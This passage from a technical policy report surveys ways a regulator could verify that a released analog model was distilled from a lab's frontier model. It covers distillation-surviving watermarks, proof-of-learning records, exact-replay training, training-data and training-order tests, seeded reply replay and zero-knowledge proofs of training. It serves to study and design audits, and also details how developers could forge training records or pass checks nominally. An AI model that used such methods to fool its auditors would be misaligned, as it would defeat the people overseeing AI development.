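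Each green list applies only after particular words, so a student can learn only the combinations it has seen, and its ordinary replies contain few of them. Sander and colleagues' test addresses this by running marked text through the student and scoring the token it predicts at each point, which requires access to the student's weights. The test found the mark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text carried it, even though the tester used marked text from the same teacher that differed from the training text. When the tester had the actual training text, 1% was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

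Repetition is a bigger problem here than in a single document, because the tester scores hundreds of thousands of predictions and the marked prompt can influence them. In one setting, student models that had never seen marked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ when the researchers skipped their extra rules against repetition. With those rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

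In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) report the most direct recent experiment, which watermarks mixture-of-experts models. They train three secretly chosen experts (sub-networks that each process only some tokens) in the later layers to favour a single fixed green list of tokens. To test a text, they run it through the marked model to find where those experts would have acted, then compare the number of green tokens that follow with the number expected from an unmarked copy. The threshold keeps false positives near 1% on each of four kinds of unwatermarked text, including human writing and text from a related unmarked model.

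For the distillation test, two marked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each wrote 40,000 passages of 512 tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model on each set. Llama 3 8B has no experts, so a student could show the mark only by learning the preference for green words. The test detected the mark in 79.2% of texts from OLMoE's student and 81.1% of texts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite's student. It flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students whose teachers had no mark.

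| Experiment | Training text | What the tester needs | Result | Unmarked comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | About 14 million tokens, 5% marked | Key, marked text and the student's weights | p below 10⁻⁵ | Average p near 0.5 |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | 40,000 passages, all from a marked teacher | Green list, secret experts, and the teacher with and without the mark | 79.2% and 81.1% of texts detected | 1.4% and 1.3% |
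| Sun and colleagues | 1,000 replies, 5% in the marked subject | Private templates and 100 replies | 57 matches, against a limit of 22 | Fails with no replies in the marked subject |

te Lintelo and colleagues list the ordinary green-list watermark as one that does not survive distillation. That is true in their setting, where a thief has the teacher's weights and can switch off the program that applies the mark. If the teacher's training text really is marked, Sander and colleagues' results apply.

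The mixture-of-experts experiment used model sizes far from those proposed for analogs. Its teachers had 7 and 16 billion parameters and its student had 8 billion, so the results do not show how well the mark would transfer to a student one-twentieth the size of its teacher.

### When the developer holds the key

The developer of an analog can alter both models, unlike the accuser in a theft case, who knows the key but cannot alter the suspect's model. Uchida and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a normal way to mark an existing model, and Adi and colleagues embedded all 100 labels in classifiers they had already trained. A laboratory with its own key could therefore put the mark directly into another company's open model and present the result as a student of its flagship. Finding the mark would prove only that someone with the key, or with marked text, had trained the model.

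A dated commitment to the key shows that the key existed before the released model did, but the laboratory could still have planted the mark directly in that model.

Liu and colleagues studied false claims that did not need access to the model. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that all of them rely on test inputs that the claimant supplies. Even at the threshold least favourable to false claims, only one of the six schemes they attacked resisted them, and not on every dataset. *FIT-Print* proposes a targeted fingerprint to resist such claims, but it too addresses models that someone else trained independently.

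One remedy Liu and colleagues consider is for the judge to verify how the claimant made its evidence. A cryptographic proof would have to cover the training of the claimant's model, which they think would take far too much computation. It also would not help with watermarks whose test inputs the claimant picks freely. Another remedy is for the judge to generate the secret inputs. For watermarks, the judge would then have to deal with every owner before deployment, even if no dispute ever arose. That would be a heavy burden in a market with thousands of models, but a regulator supervising a few frontier laboratories could probably manage it.

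### A mark that the regulator chooses

For a distilled analog, the mark has to be in the source model's outputs, since the outputs are what the student learns from. A regulator could use a green-list watermark as follows:

1. The laboratory lodges hashes of the source model, the baseline checkpoint and the distillation prompts.
2. The regulator draws a random key. It lodges a commitment to the key, the scoring rule and the pass threshold with an independent body.
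3. On a machine that both sides trust, the lodged source model answers the prompts while the regulator's program applies the green-list bias. The laboratory receives the marked text but not the key.
4. The laboratory trains the student on this text and releases it.
5. The regulator runs marked text through the released model and the baseline checkpoint, and scores each combination of words only once.

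Suppose γ is 0.25 and the regulator scores 225,000 predictions, the number that Sander and colleagues used. Chance would give about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 205. For a p-value of one in 100,000, the count has to reach about 57,130, or 25.4% green instead of 25%. The released model should reach this threshold. If the baseline also reaches it, something is wrong with the test or the declared baseline.

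| Who | What they hold | What they must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The key and a copy of the marked text | A chance to change the key after seeing the released model |
| Laboratory | The source model and the marked text | The key, until the test is over |
| Trusted machine | The source model and the key, during generation | A way for the laboratory to substitute another model |
| Independent body | The regulator's dated commitment | The key itself, before the test |

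The commitment in step 2 protects the laboratory, because a regulator that could try many keys after seeing the released model would eventually find one that gave the verdict it wanted. After the test, the regulator can publish the key and the marked text, and anyone can repeat the calculation on the public model. The regulator then needs a new key for the next analog.

The key is harder to keep secret from the laboratory than from an outsider. A laboratory that distilled on marked probabilities instead of text could compare them with its own model's unmarked probabilities and see which tokens were green. The design therefore suits distillation on text, although enough text also reveals something about the green lists.

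Basing each green list on several preceding tokens instead of one makes it harder to work out but also harder for the student to learn. In one of Sander and colleagues' experiments, the typical p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four.

### What a pass proves

If the trusted machine marked only the lodged source model's replies, a pass shows that the released model learned from text the source model wrote during this session, either directly or through another model trained on that text. This solves the sibling problem that made style-based tests unreliable, because a mid-sized relative of the source model would not carry the mark unless it had also learned from that text. The laboratory cannot produce a pass by choosing a convenient baseline or naming a different checkpoint afterwards.

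As with the tests on unmarked text, a pass is weak evidence of how much the released model learned from the source. The laboratory has the marked text, so it can transfer the mark without the key. It could briefly train another company's model on a small part of the text and release that model. Sun and colleagues' student model passed after 50 relevant replies, which is impressive in a theft case but a weakness here.

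The regulator could make nominal compliance harder by dividing the prompts at random into twenty batches, each with its own key, and requiring a signal from nearly all of them. Each batch would be 5% of the text, a share that Sander and colleagues could detect when they used a single watermark. A laboratory that had used only one or two batches would fail, but one that had used a little of every batch might still pass.

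An honest laboratory can also fail this check. If it has another model reword the replies before training, much of the mark may disappear. In tests by te Lintelo and colleagues on text produced by the marked models themselves, paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek. Mathematics and code leave less room for a mark because many of their tokens are predictable.

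Further training weakens the mark too. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time, on text written by people, the p-value for detecting the mark rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The mark was still easily detectable, but an analog might go through much longer training after distillation. A checkpoint lodged straight after distillation would help here too, because it would predate that training.

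### What it costs in quality

A mark in the source model's weights affects every customer. The mark by te Lintelo and colleagues raised the perplexity of text from their eight models by 14.0% on average and lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and by 1.8 points on a programming test. If the regulator marks only the text written for distillation, customers see no change and only the analog loses quality.

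Training on watermarked text seems to lower student models' scores on standard tests only slightly. Sander and colleagues' students averaged 15.7% on four benchmarks when all their training text was marked and 15.8% when none was. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, they scored 31.0% and 33.6%, but a student with half its text marked scored 35.0%, so much of the difference may be noise.

Benchmarks may not capture a watermark's most important drawback for an analog, which is that it can make the analog a slightly worse copy of the source model. Sander and colleagues set δ to 3, which multiplies the odds of a green word by about 20. Where the source model would choose evenly between a green and a red word, the marked text has the green one about 95% of the time, and an analog trained on that text can learn the bias. Desyatirikov also cites studies in which watermarks weakened instruction-following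 and shifted models' alignment in different directions, so some findings about an analog's safety could be effects of the watermark.

The regulator can reduce the distortion by lowering δ or marking only part of the text. When 10% of the text was marked and Sander and colleagues had the student's weights, their test still gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why the mark has to come first

If the student was trained on unmarked text, the regulator can't mark that text retroactively. It could have the source model generate new, marked text and ask the laboratory to train the released model on it, but any other model given the same extra training would also pass the test. Testing the original claim with a mark would require repeating the distillation from the baseline checkpoint on marked text, which would produce a different model from the one released.

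A laboratory may already watermark the text its source model produces for the public. If it distilled an older analog from that text, an inspector with the key could look for the mark in the analog. A match would be weak evidence, because the laboratory chose the key and could have marked the analog directly. A missing mark would also be hard to interpret, because the laboratory can generate its own training data without the program that marks replies to customers. A law that relied on watermarks would therefore have to involve the regulator before distillation began, while the analog proposal does not involve the regulator until the laboratory files its report.

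## Checking records of the training run

A planted mark shows that the released model learned from the source model's text, but not how much it learned. A record of the training run could show this. Laboratories already save checkpoints during long runs in case a machine fails, and they know which data they used and in what order. If a laboratory keeps all of this, an inspector can repeat parts of the run and check whether they produce the results the laboratory claims. But the laboratory writes the record itself, so the inspector also has to consider whether it put the record together afterwards.

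### Repeating parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a check for disputes over who trained a model. During training, the developer saves

- the weights after every k steps, where a step is one update of the weights on one batch of data
- a list of the examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings, such as the optimiser and the learning rate.

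The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. It can hold back private data until the verifier requests particular batches, because the hashes would reveal any substitution. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. Examine the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the declared random distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a record of its own.
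2. For each pass through the data, measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and select the few segments with the largest movements.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment and repeat its k steps with the recorded data and settings.
4. Measure the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is at most δ, a tolerance fixed beforehand.

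In Jia and colleagues' experiments on two image classifiers, the test on the starting weights detected that they were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one model and one step for the other. A laboratory that claimed to have trained an analog from scratch could not easily pass off a finished model as its random start. The verifier reruns the parts of training where the weights changed most, because genuine training usually proceeds in small steps, while a false join between two unrelated runs tends to produce a large jump.

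The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest repeat and much smaller than the distance between two models trained independently with the same design and data. Jia and colleagues express error as a fraction of that distance, so an error of 0.01 means that the repeat's result is 1% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

Storage grows with the number of checkpoints. A thousand checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter analog take up 16 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and more once the laboratory adds the running averages that common optimisers need to resume training. The computation required depends on the share of segments the verifier repeats. Repeating 44 of 1,000 equal segments takes 4.4% of the original computation. For the 1,000 GPU-hours of distillation in the analog proposal's budget, this is 44 GPU-hours, or about $540 at the budget's implied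 price.

### Why an honest repeat does not match

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

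A graphics processor splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different types of processor split them differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software, data order and random seed. The weights drifted further apart as training went on. Such networks can have similar overall accuracy but answer many individual questions differently.

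Jia and colleagues measured how quickly the errors build up. The error was about 0.001 when they repeated single steps of a small classifier's training, and 0.955 when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps from the same starting weights with the same batches. The repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. Switching on the software's deterministic mode reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The mode did not help with their larger classifier.

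A verifier has to repeat short segments of the training run and accept results that are close to the recorded checkpoints. A pass therefore shows only that the recorded training leads close to the next checkpoint, not that it produced that checkpoint. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to reject false segments. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) explains that no one can choose the best tolerance, because that would require a precise model of how rounding errors affect training, and none exists.

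### How many segments to check

Suppose 10% of the segments in a record are false and repeating a false segment always exposes it. A randomly chosen segment then has a 90% chance of being genuine, so 20 checks miss every false segment with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 44 checks, the probability falls below 1%. These figures hold for a run of any length if it has many more segments than the verifier checks.

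More generally, if a share f of the segments is false and a repeat exposes a false segment with probability c, then n checks miss them all with probability

$$(1-fc)^n$$

The tolerance matters because it lowers c, the chance that repeating a false segment exposes it. When 10% of segments are false, halving c from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of checks needed to get the risk of missing them all below 1% from 44 to 90. If only 1% of segments are false, the verifier needs 459 checks even when c is 1. To have a 99% chance of finding a single false segment among 1,000, the verifier has to repeat 990 of them.

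For an analog, random checks would work well against a laboratory that had skipped a large part of the distillation it claims, but they would probably miss a few hundred replies from an undeclared teacher in one segment. Tests on outputs are better suited to finding those replies, since a few hundred were enough for SCOUT to identify the most recent teacher.

Even an honest laboratory could fail this check. If each genuine segment has a 99% chance of passing, all 44 pass only 64% of the time. A regulator would have to repeat a failed segment, perhaps on the type of hardware the laboratory used, before drawing any conclusion.

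Jia and colleagues preferred to repeat the segments where the weights moved most, because random checks would rarely land on a single false join among thousands of steps. Fang and colleagues found that a selection rule known in advance lets a developer influence which segments the verifier repeats. A regulator could check both the segments with the largest movements and a random sample, drawing the sample only after the laboratory has submitted a commitment to the whole record.

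### The dispute over forged records

Later researchers produced records that passed verification without the claimed training. Fang and colleagues, who include all seven of the original researchers, replied that the first published counterexample depended on weak settings. The counterexample assumed widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, but the verifier sets both, and a shorter interval between checkpoints defeated it. They also conceded that the scheme had more fundamental weaknesses than that counterexample had shown. In their view, nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works. They recommended better models of rounding error, and commitments that would stop anyone from using a finished model to construct its training history.

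Jia and colleagues claimed only that forging a record would cost at least as much as training. That would deter a thief, who gains nothing by paying the full price of training for a stolen model, and a laboratory that wanted to save money on its analog. But a laboratory might instead want to avoid publishing a model that reveals much about its flagship, and might be willing to spend more on a false record than honest distillation would cost.

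In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to repair the scheme by having the verifier construct artificial data that would move the weights along a stretch of the recorded path. The verifier then trains new models on this data. If the record is genuine, these models should do well on real test data. The method resisted the forgeries that had defeated earlier schemes, and the verifier never sees the private training data.

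However, their verifier chooses between rival claimants by accepting the record whose artificial data gives the highest accuracy. An analog has only one claimant, so the regulator would need an absolute pass mark, which it would have to set by testing honest records of similar models. *PoLO* (2025), which proposes a chain of watermarks instead, argues that such schemes still have the privacy, cost and forgery problems of recorded training.

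### Making the run repeat exactly

The verifier would not need a tolerance if repeating the training run gave a bit-for-bit match. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this by having the trainer calculate at higher precision than the final model needs and round the result of each layer. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another processor might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor does the same. In tests on a 23-million-parameter image classifier and a 117-million-parameter language model, all three types of processor produced identical weights.

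If the auditor's rerun reproduces the trainer's weights exactly, the two can compare short hashes instead of full checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. Finding that disagreement among 1,000 checkpoints takes about ten comparisons. The rounding log for the language model took about 20 megabytes per step, less than 1/140 of the space needed to save its weights at each step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

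The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run, which would take a lot of compute for a large model. The auditor also has to copy the trainer's rounding choices, which gives the trainer a little freedom to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than 30 of the copied choices per step made any difference, and argue that this is too few to insert an arbitrary property into the model.

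Another approach fixes the order of every operation. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that does this across different hardware. Its developer, the company Gensyn, has since used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *OPEN-1B*. They published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on one ordinary graphics card, or even a laptop processor, and check that the result is identical. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together check the whole run.

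On six machines with eight processors each, training this way ran about five times slower than with standard software. The loss also ended up about 0.2 higher than in a conventional run on the same data, because the team used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown. With a fivefold slowdown for the whole analog budget, training would take 37,000 GPU-hours and cost about $455,000, which is still only about half a percent of the assumed cost of the frontier model. The lower quality may be a more serious objection, since the analog is supposed to resemble its source.

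*Hawkeye* (2026) shifts the burden to the inspector. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA processors bit for bit on ordinary processors, and the laboratory doesn't have to change its software. The inspector needs to know only which processor the laboratory used. *Hawkeye* succeeded on every large multiplication its developers tried, but a training step includes other operations that the inspector would also have to reproduce.

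When training can be repeated exactly, each spot check is decisive. If 10% of the steps in a run like Gensyn's were false, 44 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, while covering only about one step in 2,000. A perfect match shows that training on the recorded data from the recorded starting point produces the recorded weights. The laboratory could still have chosen that data or starting point after the fact.

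### Which data the run used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address this. Their verifier receives a training transcript consisting of the ordered data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. They want it to be infeasible to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same model. To achieve this, they derive the run's random seed from the data:

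$$s=H\big(h_1\,\|\,h_2\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,h_n\,\|\,r\big),\qquad h_i=H(x_i)$$

H is a hash function, the x's are the n training examples, the h's are their hashes, ‖ denotes concatenation, and r is a random number the developer chooses. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one document would change the seed, giving unrelated starting weights and a different data order. The developer therefore has to fix the dataset before knowing what weights the run will pass through, which makes it very hard to tailor examples to a desired result.

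The verifier still has to confirm that the run used the listed data, and repeating every segment would cost too much. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model remembers recent text best. They measure how well a checkpoint W has memorised an example d by

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen examples}-\text{loss on }d$$

Suppose a checkpoint's average loss on unseen text is 3.20 and its loss on a passage is 3.10. The passage's score is the difference, 0.10. If the score was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, it rose by 0.09 in the training segment between them. A rise like this, averaged over many passages, suggests that the model trained on them in that segment. The unseen examples come from the end of the shuffled order, so the developer cannot handpick them.

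Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. On average, memorisation of each segment's text peaked at the next checkpoint. They found the same pattern in public models of up to a billion parameters, and it became clearer as the models grew, although it faded near the end of training. Checkpoints they calculated without training did not show the pattern. On 1% of the data, these tests took 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and repeating suspicious segments takes more.

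The same scores can reveal whether the developer trained on less data than it claims, which is the most likely falsehood when a laboratory wants to meet a demand for identical data cheaply. The verifier finds the jump below which only 10% of unseen examples fall. Text the model trained on should rarely fall below that mark, while text the developer skipped should do so about 10% of the time. If 4% of the claimed examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of them. Because this is an upper limit, a high figure is a reason to repeat the segment but doesn't prove the claim false. In the experiments, the limit was close to the true figure for honest segments and clearly higher for segments missing even 5% of their data.

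Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code to one segment. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had moved unusually far, and repeating the segment exposed the difference. They say the method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments.

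The analog proposal requires both models to be trained on identical data, and a regulator would need transcripts from both to check this. It could compare the two lists of document hashes without reading the documents, as long as the laboratory hashed the same form of the text for both. The memorisation test could then confirm that each model was trained on the documents in its list. If the analog was trained on a seventh as many tokens as the source model, as the smallest Gemma 3 was compared with the largest, the regulator could also check that the laboratory had drawn that seventh at random from the larger list. But a laboratory that had not saved checkpoints of its frontier model, or had not derived the seed from the data, could not supply this evidence later.

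### Traces of training order in the finished model

Memorisation fades but does not vanish, and a finished model still tends to favour the text it saw later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this into a test that needs no intermediate checkpoints. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over, with traces of the older text still visible. Their test works as follows:

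1. Take a random sample of passages from the training run, along with each passage's position in the training order.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood that the suspected model assigns to each passage.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood from an unrelated reference model, because some text is easier for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation ρ between these differences and the positions.

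If the developer shuffled its data and the suspected model has no connection to the run, the order is pure chance from that model's point of view, and ρ should be close to zero. For n passages, the statistic

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

then follows a known distribution, which gives a p-value. A correlation of 0.01 is tiny, but with 100,000 passages it gives t = 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008. With a million passages, t is 10 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

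The content of the data doesn't affect this calculation. Two models trained on the same documents in different orders can produce very similar text, which was a serious problem for tests that compare outputs. The palimpsestic test should classify such models as unrelated, and it did so for two versions of the public model Pythia trained on largely the same text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia descendant and 5 million for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. After training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, an OLMo model still matched the order of its first pass through the data with a p-value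 below 10⁻⁴, though this test took 256 million tokens of queries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found an error in the documentation of a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a copy of the data without duplicates, but its likelihoods matched the training order of the copy with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The mistake was presumably innocent, but a regulator could use the same calculation to check a laboratory's description of its analog. Anyone can easily compute a released model's likelihoods, but the training order is harder to obtain. The researchers suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose it for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

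In an analogous test, the p-value is valid only if the laboratory fixed the order of the training examples before training. Someone who chooses an order after seeing the finished model can pick one that correlates with the model's likelihoods. The laboratory therefore has to file a commitment to the order in advance, and the regulator should contribute part of the random seed so that the laboratory cannot try many orders and keep a convenient one.

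A regulator could run the test with either model's training order. If the analog's likelihoods match the source model's order, the analog probably inherited weights from that run, and this would support a claim of pruning. A student distilled into fresh weights might not show this match, because it learned only from text the source model wrote. That text carries a faint trace of the training order. With 640,000 tokens written by a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model, the text-only version of the test gave a typical p-value of 0.3, and with 19 million it gave 0.0003. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether a student picks up this trace.

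The analog's own training order is more useful for checking a claim of distillation, because a match links the released file to the run described in the transcript. If the laboratory shuffled the distillation data separately, the regulator can test that stage on its own. A small dataset may not give a significant result. With 1,000 replies, the correlation has to reach about 0.07 for a p-value of 0.01, and Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1.

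### Records of a distillation run

Jia and colleagues point out that a record of one model's training cannot connect that model to a copy that learned from its outputs. Even a perfect record of the proprietary model's training is therefore no evidence that the released model derives from it. That evidence has to come from the distillation run. Repeating the run's steps is not enough, because it shows only that the released model learned from the text in the transcript, which a different model could have written.

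The inspector therefore needs to check a sample of the replies against the source model whose hash the laboratory lodged. The seeded replay proposed by Karvonen and colleagues suits this best, because the laboratory can record the seeds as the source model generates the replies. When a language model samples a token, common software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so the inspector can add the same ones to the lodged model's scores. If the highest total is 8.3 and the recorded token's total is 8.2, rounding could explain the difference. If the recorded token's total is only 5.1, and gaps this large recur, another model or other settings probably produced the reply.

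The inspector feeds in each complete reply at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. This makes it practical to check thousands of replies. If 1% of the replies came from another model, a sample of 459 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Reproducing replies exactly would be harder, since *EigenAI* (2026) finds that this requires the same type of processor throughout. Karvonen and colleagues instead set their threshold from honest runs on all the processor types they consider acceptable. This makes very small changes harder to detect, but a mid-sized relative of the flagship should differ from it far more than a 4-bit copy does, so the method could expose a substitution that tests of style would probably miss. A neighbouring checkpoint of the source model might be harder to tell apart.

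If the laboratory trained the small model on the source model's output probabilities instead of sampled text, the inspector can recalculate those probabilities and doesn't need the random seeds. If the laboratory kept the sampled text but not the seeds, the inspector can only test whether the text is statistically plausible for the source model, as with text bought from a public service.

| Link in the record | What the inspector does | False claim it could expose |
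|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Tests them for randomness, repeats the pruning, or compares them with the declared baseline | "Trained from scratch", when the student was another company's model |
| Teacher's replies | Replays a sample on the lodged source model | "Distilled from the flagship", when another model wrote the text |
| Student's training | Repeats randomly chosen segments | A long distillation that was mostly skipped |
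| Released model | Compares its hash with that of the final checkpoint | A record that belongs to a different model |

With all four links in place, the transcript shows how many tokens the student learned from each teacher and in what order, which tests on outputs could not establish. A law could then set a minimum amount of distillation that can be checked against the transcript. The weakest link is a baseline checkpoint with no training record of its own. If a laboratory starts from another developer's open model, that model's abilities may come from teachers missing from the transcript.

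In some distillation recipes, the student writes its own replies and the source model scores them, so the training data is created during training. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not cover such training, but it can handle data that arrives in large batches if the developer derives a new seed from each batch before training on it. A laboratory might adapt its recipe to work this way, though the student would then learn from replies written by a slightly older version of itself.

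All these checks expose private data, the source model's weights and the recipe for deriving the released model to the inspector. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes and results leave it. Cryptographic proofs of the same training steps could keep the data hidden even from the inspector, but they would require far more computation.

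## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

An inspector needs the source model to repeat a distillation run, but a laboratory may refuse to let outsiders handle it. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this problem because it lets a checker verify that a stated computation on committed inputs gives a stated result, while revealing nothing else about the inputs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes how a developer can use such a proof to show that a public commitment belongs to a model trained on particular data by a specific algorithm, without disclosing the weights.

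### What the laboratory would prove

For a distilled analog, the laboratory would commit to the source model, the baseline checkpoint, the prompts and the source model's replies. It would then prove two relations:

$$y_i=\mathrm{Generate}(S,x_i,r_i),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Update}(\theta_t,B_t)$$

Here S is the source model, x is a prompt, r is a random seed and y is the reply. The student's weights after t steps are θ_t, and B_t is the batch of replies used in the next step. The first relation must hold for every reply, and the second for every step from the baseline θ_0 to the released model.

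An ordinary hash fixes a file, but these proofs need a commitment that the laboratory can also open at chosen points. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a technique that handles much of the rest of the proof. Sumcheck lets someone check a sum without adding it up. This is useful because most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Suppose the laboratory holds the private numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and claims that they total 17.

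1. The laboratory finds a formula that gives the four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1. Here it is f(a,b) = 2 + 3a + b + ab. It commits to f.
2. It adds f(a,0) and f(a,1) and sends the result, 5 + 7a. The checker tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 5 and 12, and confirms that they total 17.
3. The checker picks a random a, say 4, for which 5 + 7a is 33. The laboratory sends f(4,b) = 14 + 5b. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 14 and 19, which total 33 as they should.
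4. The checker picks a random b, say 10, for which 14 + 5b is 64. It asks the laboratory to open the commitment at (4,10) and confirms that f is 64 there.

A laboratory that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line in step 2. A false line crosses the true one at no more than one value of a, so the laboratory would escape detection only if the checker happened to pick that value. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a number system with about 2²⁵⁴ values, which makes this practically impossible. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real systems also hide the messages, because the messages in this example would reveal information about the four numbers.

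Functions such as exponentials are awkward to express this way. The laboratory instead proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries, so they split larger values into five digits and look up each digit separately.

Proving each training step separately would leave the regulator with thousands of proofs. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), avoids this by chaining the proofs. After every step, the developer proves that the step was correct and that the proof for the previous steps was valid. The last proof then covers the whole run, and neither its size nor the time needed to check it grows with the number of steps.

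### From a thousand parameters to 13 billion

Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model with about 1,000 parameters, the commitments took 3,690 seconds and the 350-megabyte proof took another 600.

Kaizen proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step took 22 minutes in an early version and 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) in the published version. More recently, *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proved the training of a small text model with 12 million parameters at 70 seconds a step. The final proof takes 20 milliseconds to check.

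Proving training steps became feasible for much larger models when researchers stopped trying to prove changes to every weight. Liao and colleagues built a system that proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training small matrices added to them. Xia and colleagues later ran this system on a 13-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token input. Proving one step took 327 seconds and required a graphics processor with more than 40 gigabytes of memory. Their November 2026 overview lists no proof of training or fine-tuning for a larger model.

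| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s, after commitments | 350 MB |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million | 882 s a step | 1.63 MB for the whole run |
| Li and Fan | Text model, 12 million | 70 s a step | 165 KB for the whole run |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA on models of 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s a step | Steps not chained |

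The 13-billion figure is for a single step on a single training example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) chains LoRA steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, at 17 to 31 seconds a step, but Xia and colleagues' overview lists the size of its model as not reported. For training that changes every weight, the largest proofs, such as *zkDL* (2023), cover models with tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter student has.

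### The gap to an 8-billion-parameter student

Proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it, according to Xia and colleagues. If the same ratio held for distillation, proving the 1,000 GPU-hours in the analog proposal's budget would take a million GPU-hours. At the budget's implied price, that would cost $12.3 million, about an eighth of the assumed cost of the frontier model. Proving all 7,400 GPU-hours of the recipe would cost $91 million, about as much as the frontier model.

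The true cost would probably be higher. Ordinary distillation changes all 8 billion weights, so the laboratory would have to commit to a complete new set after each step. Each commitment would take one processor 17 to 19 minutes at the speeds Liang and colleagues measured. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites a much higher estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would put the distillation stage alone at around $6 billion.

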